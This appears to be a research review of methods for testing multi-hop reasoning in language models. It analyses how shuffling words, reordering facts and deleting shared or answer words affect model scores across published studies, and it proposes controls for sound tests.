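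Most English sentences seem to be like this. In *Studying word order through iterative shuffling*, Whitammer, Lanka and colleagues (2021) took runs of seven words from web text and had GPT-2 score all 5,040 possible orders, given the text before them. GPT-2 rated the true order most likely 83 percent of the time. They also tested BERT on whether one sentence follows from another. Shuffling the words lowered its accuracy from 84 to 66 percent, but accuracy was 79 percent when a program first arranged the shuffled words into the most likely order it could find. The shuffled words therefore still held most of the information, although BERT couldn't use it unaided.

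People can often tell who did what from the words alone. In *Experimentally measuring the redundancy of grammatical cues in transitive clauses*, Mahowald, Diachek and colleagues (2022) showed English speakers a verb and two nouns from a real sentence, in an order that didn't reveal the answer, and asked which noun did the action. The speakers were right about 89 percent of the time. Mahowald and colleagues estimate that grammar is needed to settle who did what in at most 10 to 15 percent of such clauses, often ones about two people, such as "Ray helped Lu". They point out that a language model could therefore fail on every test sentence that depends on word order and still lose only a few points on average.

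The Bamboogle result is equally compatible with a model that understands the facts and one that matches words, because the facts may still have been understandable even when scrambled. Some facts in QASC are reversible in principle. For example, wind is used to produce electricity, and electricity is used to produce wind with a fan. But a model can choose among eight options using only the association between the two words, regardless of their order.

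### Scrambled text and newer models

The best-known early result comes from *Unnatural Error Correction* (Cao, Kojima and colleagues, 2023), which scrambled all the letters inside each word of recent news sentences but kept the words in order. GPT-4 restored the sentences almost perfectly, removing 95 percent of the difference from the originals. Cao and colleagues noted that restoring text is an unusual task, which a model may fail because it has trouble with the instructions, so they also asked questions about scrambled text. On these, GPT-4 kept 87.8 percent of its performance, by a formula like the one used above for Bamboogle. Their baseline was a prompt with the letters replaced by random ones. This is a better baseline than a prompt with no facts, because it keeps the prompt's length and layout and removes only the content.

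Scrambling the words hurt performance much more in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (Duan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). One baseline shuffled the words of a passage and inserted exclamation marks at random. The researchers tested models on questions about invented entities, which no model could answer from memory, and on 100 easy arithmetic problems.

| Model | Invented entities: intact | Invented entities: shuffled | Arithmetic: intact | Arithmetic: shuffled |
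|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 99 | 29 | 58 | 18 |
| Llama 3 70B | 97 | 73 | 100 | 38 |
| GPT-4o | 98 | 61 | 95 | 25 |

Word order can determine the answer to an arithmetic problem. In one problem, Carly collects 7 starfish with 5 arms each and one with 14 arms, which makes 49 arms. The same numbers would also fit 14 starfish with 5 arms each and one with 7 arms, which makes 77. Once the words are shuffled, a reader can't tell which was meant. The exclamation marks probably account for some of the losses, but Duan and colleagues didn't test shuffling without them.

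Their main experiment used a different kind of garbled text, strings that look meaningless to people but that language models can translate back into the original. With these strings, GPT-4o scored 88 on the invented entities and 53 on the arithmetic. Strings chosen for being restorable were also much easier to answer from, which gives some support to Mehrafarin and colleagues' idea that a model's ability to answer from garbled text goes together with its ability to restore it. The result also means that text can look like nonsense to a person and still be informative to a model.

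*Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* has results for larger and more recent models, though for written reasoning instead of supplied facts. After reading its own shuffled reasoning, the model has to answer immediately. These are percentages of correct answers:

| Model | Competition maths: intact → shuffled | Science: intact → shuffled | Programming: intact → shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 78 → 78 | 58 → 48 | 56 → 0 |
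| GPT-OSS 120B | 91 → 62 | 71 → 56 | 50 → 31 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89 → 90 | 79 → 70 | 63 → 27 |

The high mathematics scores are weak evidence that the models tolerate disorder, because the answers are whole numbers that the reasoning usually states outright, often several times. Each number is a single word, so shuffling leaves it intact. Hiding the answer wherever it occurred in otherwise intact reasoning lowered GPT-OSS's score from 91 to 73 percent. In programming, word order is a large part of the answer, and every model's score fell sharply. In science, the models kept only part of the improvement that reasoning text gave them over having none: about 55 percent for OLMo, 42 percent for GPT-OSS and 71 percent for DeepSeek.

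A much smaller model, Llama 3.2 1B, behaves similarly. In *The Readout Shortcut* (2026), it kept 77 percent of its accuracy on school arithmetic after the researchers shuffled the words of its own correct solutions. They attribute this to the model copying numbers from the text. Neither experiment shows whether the model followed the scrambled argument or only found the answer in it. The same problem arises whenever the supplied facts contain the answer.

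### Building a sound version of the test

A reversible fact only works as a test if the prompt also contains a competing answer. Suppose the question is "Who taught the winner of the race?" and the facts are "Ben won the race" and "Ada taught Ben". Ada is the only person in the prompt besides Ben, so a model can answer correctly however the words are arranged. If the prompt also includes "Ben taught Cy", both Ada and Cy share a sentence with "Ben" and "taught", and only word order shows which of them taught Ben.

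| The two sentences about teaching | Who taught Ben? |
|---|---|
| Ada taught Ben. Ben taught Cy. | Ada |
| Ben was taught by Ada. Cy was taught by Ben. | Ada |
| Ben taught Ada. Cy taught Ben. | Cy |
| Taught Ben Ada. Ben Cy taught. | Ada or Cy |

With items like these, the intact sentences provide most of the evidence. A model that ignores word order will be right about half the time, so a score near 100% shows that it uses order. Shuffling the words serves as a control, because it removes the information needed to answer and even a perfect reader should drop to about half. A model that stays well above half must be getting the answer from somewhere else, such as memory or a pattern in how the tester wrote the items.

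The reworded and swapped versions are a sharper test than shuffling, because we can predict a particular answer for each. The passive sentences reverse the order of the names without changing who taught whom, so a model that simply takes the first name as the teacher will get them wrong. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, built 94 sets of sentences this way, using examples like "the lawyer saved the author". They compared the sentences' internal activity in four models, including the 7B version of LLaMA 2 before its chat training. Overall, the activity reflected the grammar of a sentence much more than who did what to whom, whereas people's judgements of similarity did take the roles into account. Some attention heads did track the roles. Denning and colleagues didn't ask the models any questions, so a model of this kind might still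 answer correctly, but it would be unwise to assume so.

Each fact also needs several random shuffles, especially if it is short. "Ada taught Ben" has only six orders, including the original and "Ben taught Ada", which is clear but false. A model that interprets the false version correctly will be marked wrong. Testers should leave both out of the shuffled set. Chen and colleagues used six shuffles per sentence, which is a reasonable minimum for longer facts.

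A single shuffle can also happen to leave much of the word order intact. In a sentence of n different words, any two neighbours stay together in the same order with probability 1/n, so on average (n − 1)/n pairs survive, or just under one. The shuffled climate fact keeps three of its nine pairs ("generally described", "in terms" and "terms of"). The fact about clouds keeps six of twelve, where one or two would be typical even allowing for its repeated words. These examples may be unusual, but if many of the shuffles were like this, the scores overstate how well the models cope with thoroughly scrambled words. Light shuffling may have little effect on accuracy. In *Computation Mechanism Behind LLM Position Generalization* (2025), moving 5 percent of the words by up to five places lowered accuracy by only 0.6 percent. Reporting how many neighbouring pairs survived would let readers judge how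 thoroughly each fact was scrambled.

Shuffling one fact at a time also helps. Mehrafarin and colleagues always shuffled both, so we can't tell from their scores whether a model depended on the word order in fact 1, in fact 2 or in neither. When they combined shuffling with nonsense names, the scores fell much further.

Finally, people should try the same questions with the same shuffled facts, preferably about invented people and places so that they can't answer from memory. Mehrafarin and colleagues didn't do this. If people can still answer most of the questions, the shuffled facts have kept their meaning, and a model's high score doesn't show that it ignores meaning. If people do no better than chance but the model does, the model is using a shortcut, and the tester can start looking for it.

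## Changing the order in which the facts appear

Fact reordering changes the order of the sentences but not their wording. It would be easy to do with Mehrafarin and colleagues' questions, since two facts have only two orders. For the Citibank question, forward order puts the founding date before the sentence about President Madison, so the facts follow the steps of the reasoning. Backward order puts the sentence about Madison first.

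Reordering whole facts doesn't change the information they contain or the correct answer, whereas shuffling the words inside a fact can destroy information. An ideal reasoner would therefore score the same on either order of the facts. The exception is text whose order carries meaning, such as a story in which one event happens and "then" another, so a tester has to leave such items out.

### The 2024 experiments on logic and arithmetic

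The best-known results are dated because they come from 2023 models. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024) wrote logic problems with made-up words for *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*. Each problem listed facts ("Alice is jag"), rules ("If fum, then wozz") and something to prove ("Is Alice wozz?"). The conclusion was always true, and a model got credit only if every step of its written proof was valid.

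The researchers changed only the order of the rules. They measured each order with Kendall's tau, which compares every pair of rules with forward order, the order in which the proof uses them:

τ = (pairs in forward order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs

Forward order has a τ of 1, backward order has −1, and an order unrelated to the proof has about 0. The 27,000 problems covered five values of τ, proofs of 4 to 12 rules, and 0, 5 or 10 irrelevant rules. These are the percentages of valid proofs for problems that needed 12 rules. "Mixed" is the average for τ of 0.5, 0 and −0.5.

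| Model | Irrelevant rules | Forward | Mixed | Backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 0 | 97 | 81 | 84 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 10 | 58 | 40 | 47 |
| PaLM 2-L | 0 | 88 | 67 | 58 |
| PaLM 2-L | 10 | 37 | 18 | 16 |

PaLM 2-L, a Google model, lost 30 points in backward order even without irrelevant rules. Gemini 1.0 Pro fell further, from 66 to 23 percent, in mixed order on proofs of seven rules. Irrelevant rules lowered all the scores and increased the proportion lost when the order changed. In mixed order, GPT-4-turbo lost 16 percent of its forward score without irrelevant rules and 30 percent with ten.

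But when the proof needed only four rules and there were no irrelevant ones, GPT-4-turbo scored about 99 percent in every order. A two-fact question is even shorter, so the large drops in this experiment don't imply a large drop on questions like the one about Citibank. Gemini 1.0 Pro, however, lost 16 points even with four rules.

The errors seem to come from the models' tendency to apply the rules in the order listed. When the next rule wasn't usable yet, they often invented the fact it needed. Invented facts spoiled 8.5 percent of PaLM 2-L's 12-rule proofs when the rules were in forward order and 30 percent when they were in backward order. Chen and colleagues also moved the relevant rules as a block to the beginning, middle or end of the problem, and PaLM 2-L's scores hardly changed. So the order of the rules relative to each other mattered much more than their place in the prompt.

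For arithmetic, the researchers built R-GSM, a set of 220 school word problems whose sentences they reordered. In one problem, Thomas withdraws $1,000 in $20 bills and loses 10 bills on the way home. The reordered version mentions the loss only at the end, and all four models subtracted the lost bills last, after accounting for the money he spent, tripled and exchanged.

| Model | Original order | Rewritten order |
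|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 94 | 85 |
| PaLM 2-L | 86 | 80 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 81 | 69 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 67 | 52 |

These drops probably overstate the effect of a typical reordering, because the people rewriting the problems had help from a program that tried different orders until one made a model fail. They could use that order if it kept the answer the same. R-GSM shows that some orders make models fail, but not how common those orders are.

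### Why one-way reading can make order matter

Most current language models are decoder-only transformers, in which each word can draw on the words before it but not on the words after it. Researchers call this causal attention. Once the model has processed a word, later text doesn't change the result. Suppose the prompt gives the question about Citibank, then the facts in forward order:

1. The question mentions Citibank.
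2. Fact 1 says Citibank was founded in 1812. The model can look back at the question and register 1812 as the year that matters.
3. Fact 2 says the President in 1812 was James Madison. The model can look back at the year it has just registered, so it can already treat Madison as the likely answer.

In backward order, the model reads about Madison before anything has connected 1812 with Citibank, so it can represent him only as the President in 1812. When it reaches fact 1, it can't go back and reinterpret the earlier sentence, so it has to look up 1812 again, either while it processes fact 1 or when it starts to answer.

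A model can therefore still answer the question when the facts are in backward order, but it may need an additional lookup, and it has a limited number of layers in which to do it. The model can avoid this limit by writing out its reasoning. Everything it writes comes after both facts, so it can write "1812" and then search for that year in either of them.

Causal attention doesn't always favour forward order, however, because the easier order depends on the procedure the model has learned. The k-hop task of Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky requires backward order. The three-layer network that Guo and colleagues trained starts from the end of the prompt, and its method should work in either order.

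### Testing the explanation

In a decoder-only language model, each word of the prompt can draw only on the words before it. Flan-T5 is an encoder-decoder model, and its encoder lets each word draw on the words after it too. In *Masking in Multi-hop QA*, Huang, Vougiouklis and colleagues (2025) compared five sizes of Flan-T5 with eight decoder-only models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They used 2,417 MuSiQue questions, each with up to 20 documents, and arranged the relevant documents in forward order, backward order or the dataset's own order, which is unrelated to the reasoning.

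They also trained the decoder-only models on MuSiQue, once with ordinary causal attention and once with attention in both directions across the prompt. The figures below are averages of their results over the models in each group.

| Models | Accuracy, dataset's own order | Forward score minus backward score |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 | 38.4 | 3.2 |
| Decoder-only, answering directly | 23.5 | 0.3 |
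| Decoder-only, with chain of thought | 28.0 | 0.7 |
| Decoder-only, trained on MuSiQue | 49.4 | 4.3 |
| Decoder-only, trained with two-way attention | 52.6 | 1.6 |

The last two rows are the best evidence for the explanation. Two-way attention raised the accuracy of all eight models by 0.5 to 7.8 points and cut the average advantage of forward order from 4.3 points to 1.6.

Causal attention doesn't explain the other rows well. Flan-T5 reads in both directions and still did better in forward order, while the decoder-only models, which read in one direction, mostly showed no consistent preference before training on MuSiQue. Huang and colleagues found no forward preference in T0, another encoder-decoder family, and concluded that Flan-T5's preference came from its training data. Training may also partly explain Flan-T5's high scores. Qwen 2.5 14B scored 37 percent before training on MuSiQue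 and 64 percent after, compared with 56 percent for the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5. Order seems to matter partly because of causal attention and partly because of how a model was trained.

Repeating the prompt is another way to test the explanation, because the model can use the whole first copy as context for every word in the second. A prompt that gives fact 2, fact 1, fact 2, fact 1 contains the forward order in the middle. In *Unleashing Multi-Hop Reasoning Potential in Large Language Models*, Yu, Kim and colleagues (2024) repeated the documents once for five models. Scores on HotpotQA's bridge questions rose by 4 to 9 points for all five. Scores on comparison questions, which don't require using one document to find the next, fell for four of the five. These results are roughly what one would expect if repetition helps mainly by supplying a better order.

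In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) repeated whole prompts for seven commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When the models answered without written reasoning, repetition clearly helped in 47 of 70 comparisons and never clearly hurt. Padding the prompts with full stops to the same length didn't help, so the extra length alone didn't explain the improvement. When the models reasoned step by step, repetition helped in only 5 of 28 comparisons and hurt in one. They point out that such reasoning often begins by restating parts of the prompt anyway.

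### Reordering doesn't separate composing from shortcuts

A program that ignores order altogether, and only counts which words the question, facts and answer options share, would score the same however the facts were arranged. Sensitivity to order therefore counts against that kind of word matching. But other shortcuts do depend on order, and so do some ways of composing. Here are four procedures applied to the Citibank question:

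| Procedure | Forward order | Backward order | Does it compose the facts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return the only person named | James Madison | James Madison | No |
| Return the last name or date | James Madison | 1812 | No |
| Find Citibank's year, then search both facts for it | James Madison | James Madison | Yes |
| Read the facts once, following only links already found | James Madison | No answer | Yes |

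A drop in backward order shows that the model's procedure is fragile, but not whether the model was composing the facts, because the second and fourth procedures would both cause a drop. The second is especially relevant because forward order puts the fact with the answer last, and Huang and colleagues found that models tend to pay most attention to the last document. That tendency may explain some of the advantage of forward order.

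People's reasoning also depends on order. Chen and colleagues describe a 1997 study by Girotto and colleagues, which found that order affected people on harder inferences (if P then Q; not Q; so not P) but not on the simplest ones (if P then Q; P; so Q). Few would conclude from this that people only match words. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that reversing the premises stopped most of the tested models from making many errors typical of people. Chen and colleagues argue that models are much more sensitive to order than people are, but they didn't give their own problems to people, and many readers would probably struggle with twelve rules about "fum" and "wozz" in random order.

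Equal scores in both orders are just as hard to interpret. If a question can be answered from fact 2 alone, moving fact 1 should hardly matter. Such questions were common even on MuSiQue. Flan-T5 XL scored 54 percent with all the documents on two-fact questions whose first half it couldn't answer from memory, and 39 percent after Huang and colleagues removed the first relevant document. Averaging over all the questions dilutes any order effect on those that need both facts, so a tester should report it separately for the questions that pass the single-fact test.

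Averages can also hide changes that cancel out. Yu and colleagues tried every order of the relevant documents for each MuSiQue question and compared the order that made the correct answer most probable with the one that made it least probable. The gap was at least 10 points and as much as 26, far more than the average differences in the table above. This shows that order changes many individual answers, but not that forward order is generally best. Picking the best and worst order separately for each question is also bound to produce a gap.

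### Newer models

Later experiments also found that order can matter, but they differ on which order is best. In *ReCogLab*, Liu, Prior and colleagues (2025) gave models such as GPT-4o and Gemini Pro chains of comparisons, like "B is larger than C". Nearly all did better when the statements followed the chain than when they came in random order. Reverse order also gave better results than random order, which one-way reading alone wouldn't explain. This was perhaps because neighbouring statements still had an item in common.

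*Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) found that changing the order of just two premises could help one model and hurt another. For one type of chained inference, putting the more specific premise first raised Code Llama 13B's score from 0 to about 80 percent but lowered GPT-4 Turbo's. In *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models* (2025), shuffling a set of witness statements helped GPT-4o and hurt Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o worked through the statements from top to bottom, and in one example the shuffled order happened to suit the problem better.

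Changing the order of the facts affects models much less when they reason at length before answering, at least on simple tasks. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) described lines of 4 to 1,024 people with sentences like "Amy is in front of Bob", then asked about the two people at the ends. They asked each question again after reshuffling the sentences and rewording some of them ("Bob is behind Amy"). GPT-5.4 gave the same answer to both versions 79 percent of the time without reasoning and 99 percent of the time at its highest reasoning setting, where nearly all its answers were right.

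Only reshuffling the sentences changed the accuracy of the GPT models tested without extended reasoning by at most 1.4 points. Rewording all the sentences lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy by another 9 points and GPT-5's by another 11, so the wording mattered much more than the order. But the sentences were in random order both before and after the reshuffling, so this doesn't show how the models would have done with the sentences in forward order. The questions also allow a shortcut that works whatever order the sentences are in and doesn't require following the chain. A person at either end of the line appears in only one sentence, and if that sentence puts her in front of somebody, she must be first.

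The study also shows why testers should compare answers question by question. If b questions are right only in the first version and c only in the second, out of n, then

change in score = (c − b) / n
share of questions that flipped = (b + c) / n

For GPT-5-mini, b was 278, c was 314 and n was 1,800. Its score changed by only 2 points, but its answers to 33 percent of the questions flipped between right and wrong. Some flips may come from randomness in the model's output, so a tester should also run the same prompt twice and count how many answers flip.

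Order still affects how well models solve harder logic problems. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) tested whether reasoning models could tell if a list of conditions could all be true together. Reordering the conditions significantly changed performance on every type of problem. On one type, shuffling improved performance, apparently because it separated neighbouring conditions that had misled the models.

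A model that answers correctly in every order may still represent the order internally. In *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning*, Tao (2026) gave 16 small models rules like F(3) = 7 and G(7) = −2, mixed with rules from rival chains, and asked for G(F(3)). Each problem appeared in 50 orders. The internal activity of more accurate models distinguished the orders more clearly, with rank correlations of 0.62 to 0.86 across three versions of the task. The link became inconclusive for three-step chains once Tao allowed for model size, and the measure may pick up superficial differences in position. Still, these models don't seem to get the right answer by discarding the order.

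### Training on reordered facts

If models prefer the orders they have practised, training on shuffled facts might remove the preference. He, He and colleagues (2025), in *Order Doesn't Matter, But Reasoning Does*, trained three models on logic problems in their original order, then on the same problems plus a shuffled copy of each. These are average scores on three sets of problems:

| Model | Trained on original order: original → shuffled test | Trained on both: original → shuffled test |
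|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.9 → 61.8 | 70.7 → 69.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 54.9 → 52.9 | 63.1 → 62.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 44.2 → 44.5 | 58.7 → 58.4 |

Training on shuffled copies raised every score by 7 to 14 points, and it helped even when He and colleagues kept the number of training steps equal. But it raised scores on both tests by about the same amount. The gap between the tests shrank for Llama 2 and grew slightly for Llama 3, but it was never more than 2 points, so order had little effect to begin with. Training on more varied examples seems to have made the models better at the problems generally.

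The MuSiQue results are stronger evidence that random order in training isn't enough to prevent a forward preference. The relevant documents in the training set came in an order unrelated to the reasoning, yet the decoder-only models trained on them developed a forward preference that they had mostly lacked before.

Rewarding consistent answers directly has had mixed results. Jiang and Zhai trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning, with a bonus for consistent answers across four versions of the same problem. On problems with "front" and "behind", words they had kept out of training, accuracy rose from 56 to 81 percent on the original version and from 53 to 75 percent on the reshuffled and reworded one, but the gap between the two versions widened from 2 points to 6.

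## Deleting the shared words and the answer words

Shuffling and reordering leave every word of the facts in the prompt, so a model can still match words. Deletion removes some of the matching words. Mehrafarin and colleagues tried four deletions, one at a time, in the facts of the test question.

The table shows what each deletion does to one of the study's worked examples, chosen because its facts are short. The question is "What type of water formation is formed by clouds?", and the answer is "beads". The study never edited this example, but the table applies the study's deletion rule, which also removes small words like "of".

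| Deleted words | What is left of fact 1 | What is left of fact 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Beads of water are formed by water vapor condensing. | Clouds are made of water vapor. |
| Those fact 1 shares with the question | Beads are vapor condensing. | (unchanged) |
| Those fact 2 shares with the question | (unchanged) | are made vapor. |
| Those the two facts share | Beads formed by condensing. | Clouds made. |
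| The answer | of water are formed by water vapor condensing. | (unchanged) |

The bridge here is water vapor. Deleting the words that the two facts share removes it completely, but the two deletions based on the question leave "vapor" in both facts. If a model combines the facts through the bridge, removing it should stop the model from answering.

### The results and the authors' reading

The table shows percentages of correct answers for QASC and ROUGE-1 scores for Bamboogle, with the change from the main prompt in brackets. Mehrafarin and colleagues deleted the answer's words only for QASC and reported no Bamboogle scores for LLaMA 2 7B.

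| Deleted words | QASC: LLaMA 2 13B | QASC: LLaMA 2 7B | QASC: Flan-T5 | Bamboogle: LLaMA 2 13B | Bamboogle: Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 74 | 97 | 74 | 96 |
| Fact 1 and question | 85 (−5) | 45 (−29) | 93 (−4) | 62 (−12) | 96 (0) |
| Fact 2 and question | 86 (−4) | 49 (−25) | 95 (−2) | 71 (−3) | 92 (−4) |
| Fact 1 and fact 2 | 88 (−2) | 47 (−27) | 90 (−7) | 70 (−4) | 84 (−12) |
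| The answer | 75 (−15) | 40 (−34) | 83 (−14) | | |

Mehrafarin and colleagues conclude that no single linking word matters much and that the models depend on the answer's words appearing in the facts. They add that the models may already have learned many of the QASC answers.

The drop after deleting the answer is poor evidence for this. Without "James Madison", fact 2 of the Citibank question reads "The President of the United States in 1812 was", so even someone who correctly follows the chain from Citibank to 1812 can't get the answer from that fact. A model that combines the facts should therefore lose points here, just like a model that only looks for answer words.

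LLaMA 2 13B also did better without the answer's words than their reading would suggest. It scored 75, compared with 55 when it had no facts, so it was probably getting something else from them. The answer options can help it fill the gap. If a fact reads "is generally described in terms of temperature and moisture" and the options include "storm" and "climate", a reader can work out which one is missing. But some of the 20 points may come from the worked deductions, which the closed-book prompt lacked. The deletion may also have missed some answers, because Mehrafarin and colleagues describe removing the answer as a sequence of words, and the facts sometimes have it in different words. In the wind question, the answer is "electricity production", but the fact has "producing electricity".

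Their argument depends more on the linking words. Deleting them from both facts lowered LLaMA 2 13B's score by only 2 points on QASC and 4 on Bamboogle, and either drop could be due to chance.

On QASC this means little, because the models could answer most of the questions with one fact. Flan-T5 scored 94 or 95 with a whole fact missing, so we would expect scores like its 93 and 95 when one fact lost only a few words. The deletions based on the question may also have been small. Khot and colleagues report that in 96 percent of their questions, at least one of the two facts shares fewer than three words with the question and answer combined, not counting common words like "the", so the deletion removes at most two content words from that fact.

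The Bamboogle result is harder to dismiss. LLaMA 2 13B knew few of the answers and scored no more than 28 with one fact, which suggested that it needed both. Yet it scored 70 with the bridge gone. For the question about the first African American mayor of the country's most populous city, the deletion leaves roughly this:

- Fact 1: most populous in United States is
- Fact 2: first African American mayor of was David Dinkins

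The prompt no longer mentions New York, but Dinkins is still the only mayor in it. The simplest explanation is that LLaMA 2 returned the one phrase of the right type. If so, its score of 10 with fact 2 alone probably came from declining to answer, or from the lack of deductions in that prompt, rather than from failing to find the name. This explanation also weakens the earlier inference that LLaMA 2 used both facts when their words were shuffled.

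The high score may instead reflect a reasonable assumption. The two facts belong together in every worked example, so a sensible reader would assume that they do here too, and that Dinkins was mayor of the city that fact 1 is about. Most people would probably also answer "Dinkins". The score shows that LLaMA 2 didn't need the bridge for most of these questions, but not that it ignores the bridge when it is there.

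Two of the Bamboogle scores fell by 12 points, which is about the most that chance could produce. Deleting the words that fact 1 shares with the question, which turns "Citibank was founded in 1812" into "1812", lowered LLaMA 2's score. Deleting the words that the two facts share lowered Flan-T5's. Flan-T5 had scored 95 without fact 1, so it can't have needed the bridge to fact 1, and the likelier cause is damage to fact 2. For instance, this deletion would have removed any part of an answer that also occurred in fact 1.

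### The 7B model doesn't fit the summary

In their introduction, Mehrafarin and colleagues say that removing overlapping words has "no significant impact on performance". That is wrong for LLaMA 2 7B, which lost 25 to 29 points on QASC, where a gap of about 3 points is unlikely to be chance. Its scores of 45 to 49 were barely above the 43 it got with no facts. Removing a few words from one fact lowered its score about as much as removing the whole fact, although the single-fact prompts also lacked deductions.

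They acknowledge in their results that the smaller model is more susceptible, and suggest that larger models can use other patterns instead. They then leave the smaller model out of the Bamboogle experiments because it "mirrors" the 13B model's behaviour, though it clearly doesn't on the deletions. As a result, there are no Bamboogle results for the one model that seemed to depend on linking words.

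The 7B model lost about as much from the deletions based on the question, which needn't touch the bridge, as from the one that removes the bridge, so its losses don't show that it was the one composing the facts. Perhaps broken sentences confuse a weaker model. Shuffled facts are broken sentences too, though, and Mehrafarin and colleagues describe the effect of shuffling on their models as minimal. The 7B model may instead have needed the shared words, in any order, to connect the facts to the question. A tester could check this by deleting the same number of unshared words and seeing whether the score falls as far, but the study has no such control.

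### An earlier test on reading comprehension

The best precedent is an experiment on BERT-large, the bigger version of BERT. In *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets*, Sugawara, Stenetorp and colleagues (2019) trained the model on ten question sets and altered the test texts in 12 ways, each meant to remove what one reading skill depends on. They divided words into function words, such as "the", "of" and "not", and content words, which are all the rest.

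| What the model received | HotpotQA score | Share of original score kept, average of ten sets |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | 63.6 | 100% |
| Content words only | 56.2 | 89% |
| Function words only | 7.8 | 51% |
| Only the sentences most like the question | 16.9 | 70% |
| No logical words ("not", "every", "if") | 62.1 | 99% |

BERT did not need most of the grammar. When it was also trained on content words alone, its HotpotQA score rose to 61.7, almost as high as with the full text. It did poorly on HotpotQA when given only the sentences that shared the most words with the question. This fits the design of two-fact questions, in which the fact that gives the answer may share few words with the question.

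Sugawara and colleagues reason that if a model answers a question correctly both before and after a deletion, the question didn't require what they deleted. If the model fails afterwards, they conclude only that this particular model needed it, since another model might not. By this logic, the 7B model's losses are weak evidence about whether QASC requires linking words, because the 13B model mostly managed without them.

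Their rule for correct answers has an exception that matters a great deal for bridges. If a reader guesses the deleted word and uses it, the question still requires that word, even though deleting it didn't prevent a correct answer. To check for this, the researchers examined 20 questions from each of two sets, SQuAD and RACE, all of which BERT had answered correctly with the full text. With only the content words left, people could answer all of the SQuAD questions and 95 percent of the RACE questions. They could guess missing function words in 55 percent of the SQuAD questions and 15 percent of the RACE questions, but never needed the guessed words for the answer.

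Unlike a function word, a bridge is needed to combine the facts, but it's often easy to guess. A reader who sees "Beads formed by condensing" and "Clouds made" will probably think of water vapor. Mehrafarin and colleagues didn't check how often people could restore the deleted words, so a steady score could mean either that the models never used the bridge or that they filled it in.

Deleting function words as well makes the scores harder to interpret. *LLM-Microscope* (2025) reports that removing punctuation and common function words consistently lowered several language models' accuracy on a general knowledge test, with larger drops on long texts with scattered facts. *An Empirical Study on Prompt Compression for Large Language Models* (2025) found that removing "the" barely affected question answering but removing "a" harmed it somewhat. Some of the losses in the 2024 study may therefore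 be unrelated to linking words.

### Deletion tests on newer models

Newer models can often supply a missing link themselves, at least in a short prompt. *NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) tests models on questions that share almost no words with the fact that answers them. For example, a model reads that someone lives next to the Semper Opera House and has to say which character has been to Dresden, which requires knowing that the opera house is there. GPT-4o scored 99.3 percent in short texts and 69.7 percent in texts of about 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Putting matching words back restored its accuracy. A prompt with only two facts is very short, so deleting a well-known link would be a weak test of a model like GPT-4o.

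The closest deletion tests from 2026 remove whole pieces of information. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) used CLADDER, a program that generates yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. Each question describes which things influence which, then gives some probabilities. The formal method gives no definite answer without the description, but removing it lowered the scores of five frontier models by only 0.6 to 4.2 points.

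A model can answer many of the questions by comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question asks about an increase or a decrease. A simple statistical classifier that used only surface features of the text got 87 percent right. Clarke and colleagues think the frontier models learned such patterns from copies of CLADDER in their training data. They can't inspect that data, but they showed that the patterns are easy to learn. Four open models that had probably not seen CLADDER scored between 52 and 64 percent, and all passed 80 percent after training on 2,000 examples. Flan-T5's training on QASC raises the same concern. A capable model could also assume the simplest causal arrangement when the question doesn't give one, much as a reader assumes that the edited Bamboogle facts belong together.

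Majmudar and Filatova (2026), in *Load-Bearing Context*, deleted one example from each of 53 puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad. A puzzle gives phrases in an unfamiliar language with English translations, and the solver has to work out the rules and translate new phrases. In a puzzle about Pali, only one example contains the word *hoti* ("is"), and two of the questions need it. They deleted either the example that the most questions depended on or one chosen at random, and told the models to answer "N/A" if they lacked the information. These are the shares of exactly correct answers, with abstentions counted as wrong:

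| Model | All examples | Random example deleted | Needed example deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.66 |

The models rarely abstained. The drops are small partly because a deletion usually affects only a few of a puzzle's questions. In seven of the 53 puzzles, no single deletion removed a needed word, so calling the deleted words "needed" is too strong for those puzzles.

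Majmudar and Filatova found 21 puzzles on which Gemini did at least as well after a deletion that it had separately judged to make the puzzle unsolvable. On a Cherokee puzzle, its score rose from 0.70 to 0.90. Gemini may have remembered the published puzzles, inferred the missing word from general patterns in languages, or rebuilt it from parts that occur in other examples. But its score didn't change on 14 of the 21, which could also happen if it had already got the affected questions wrong. Each model tried each version only once, so some of the seven improvements may be luck.

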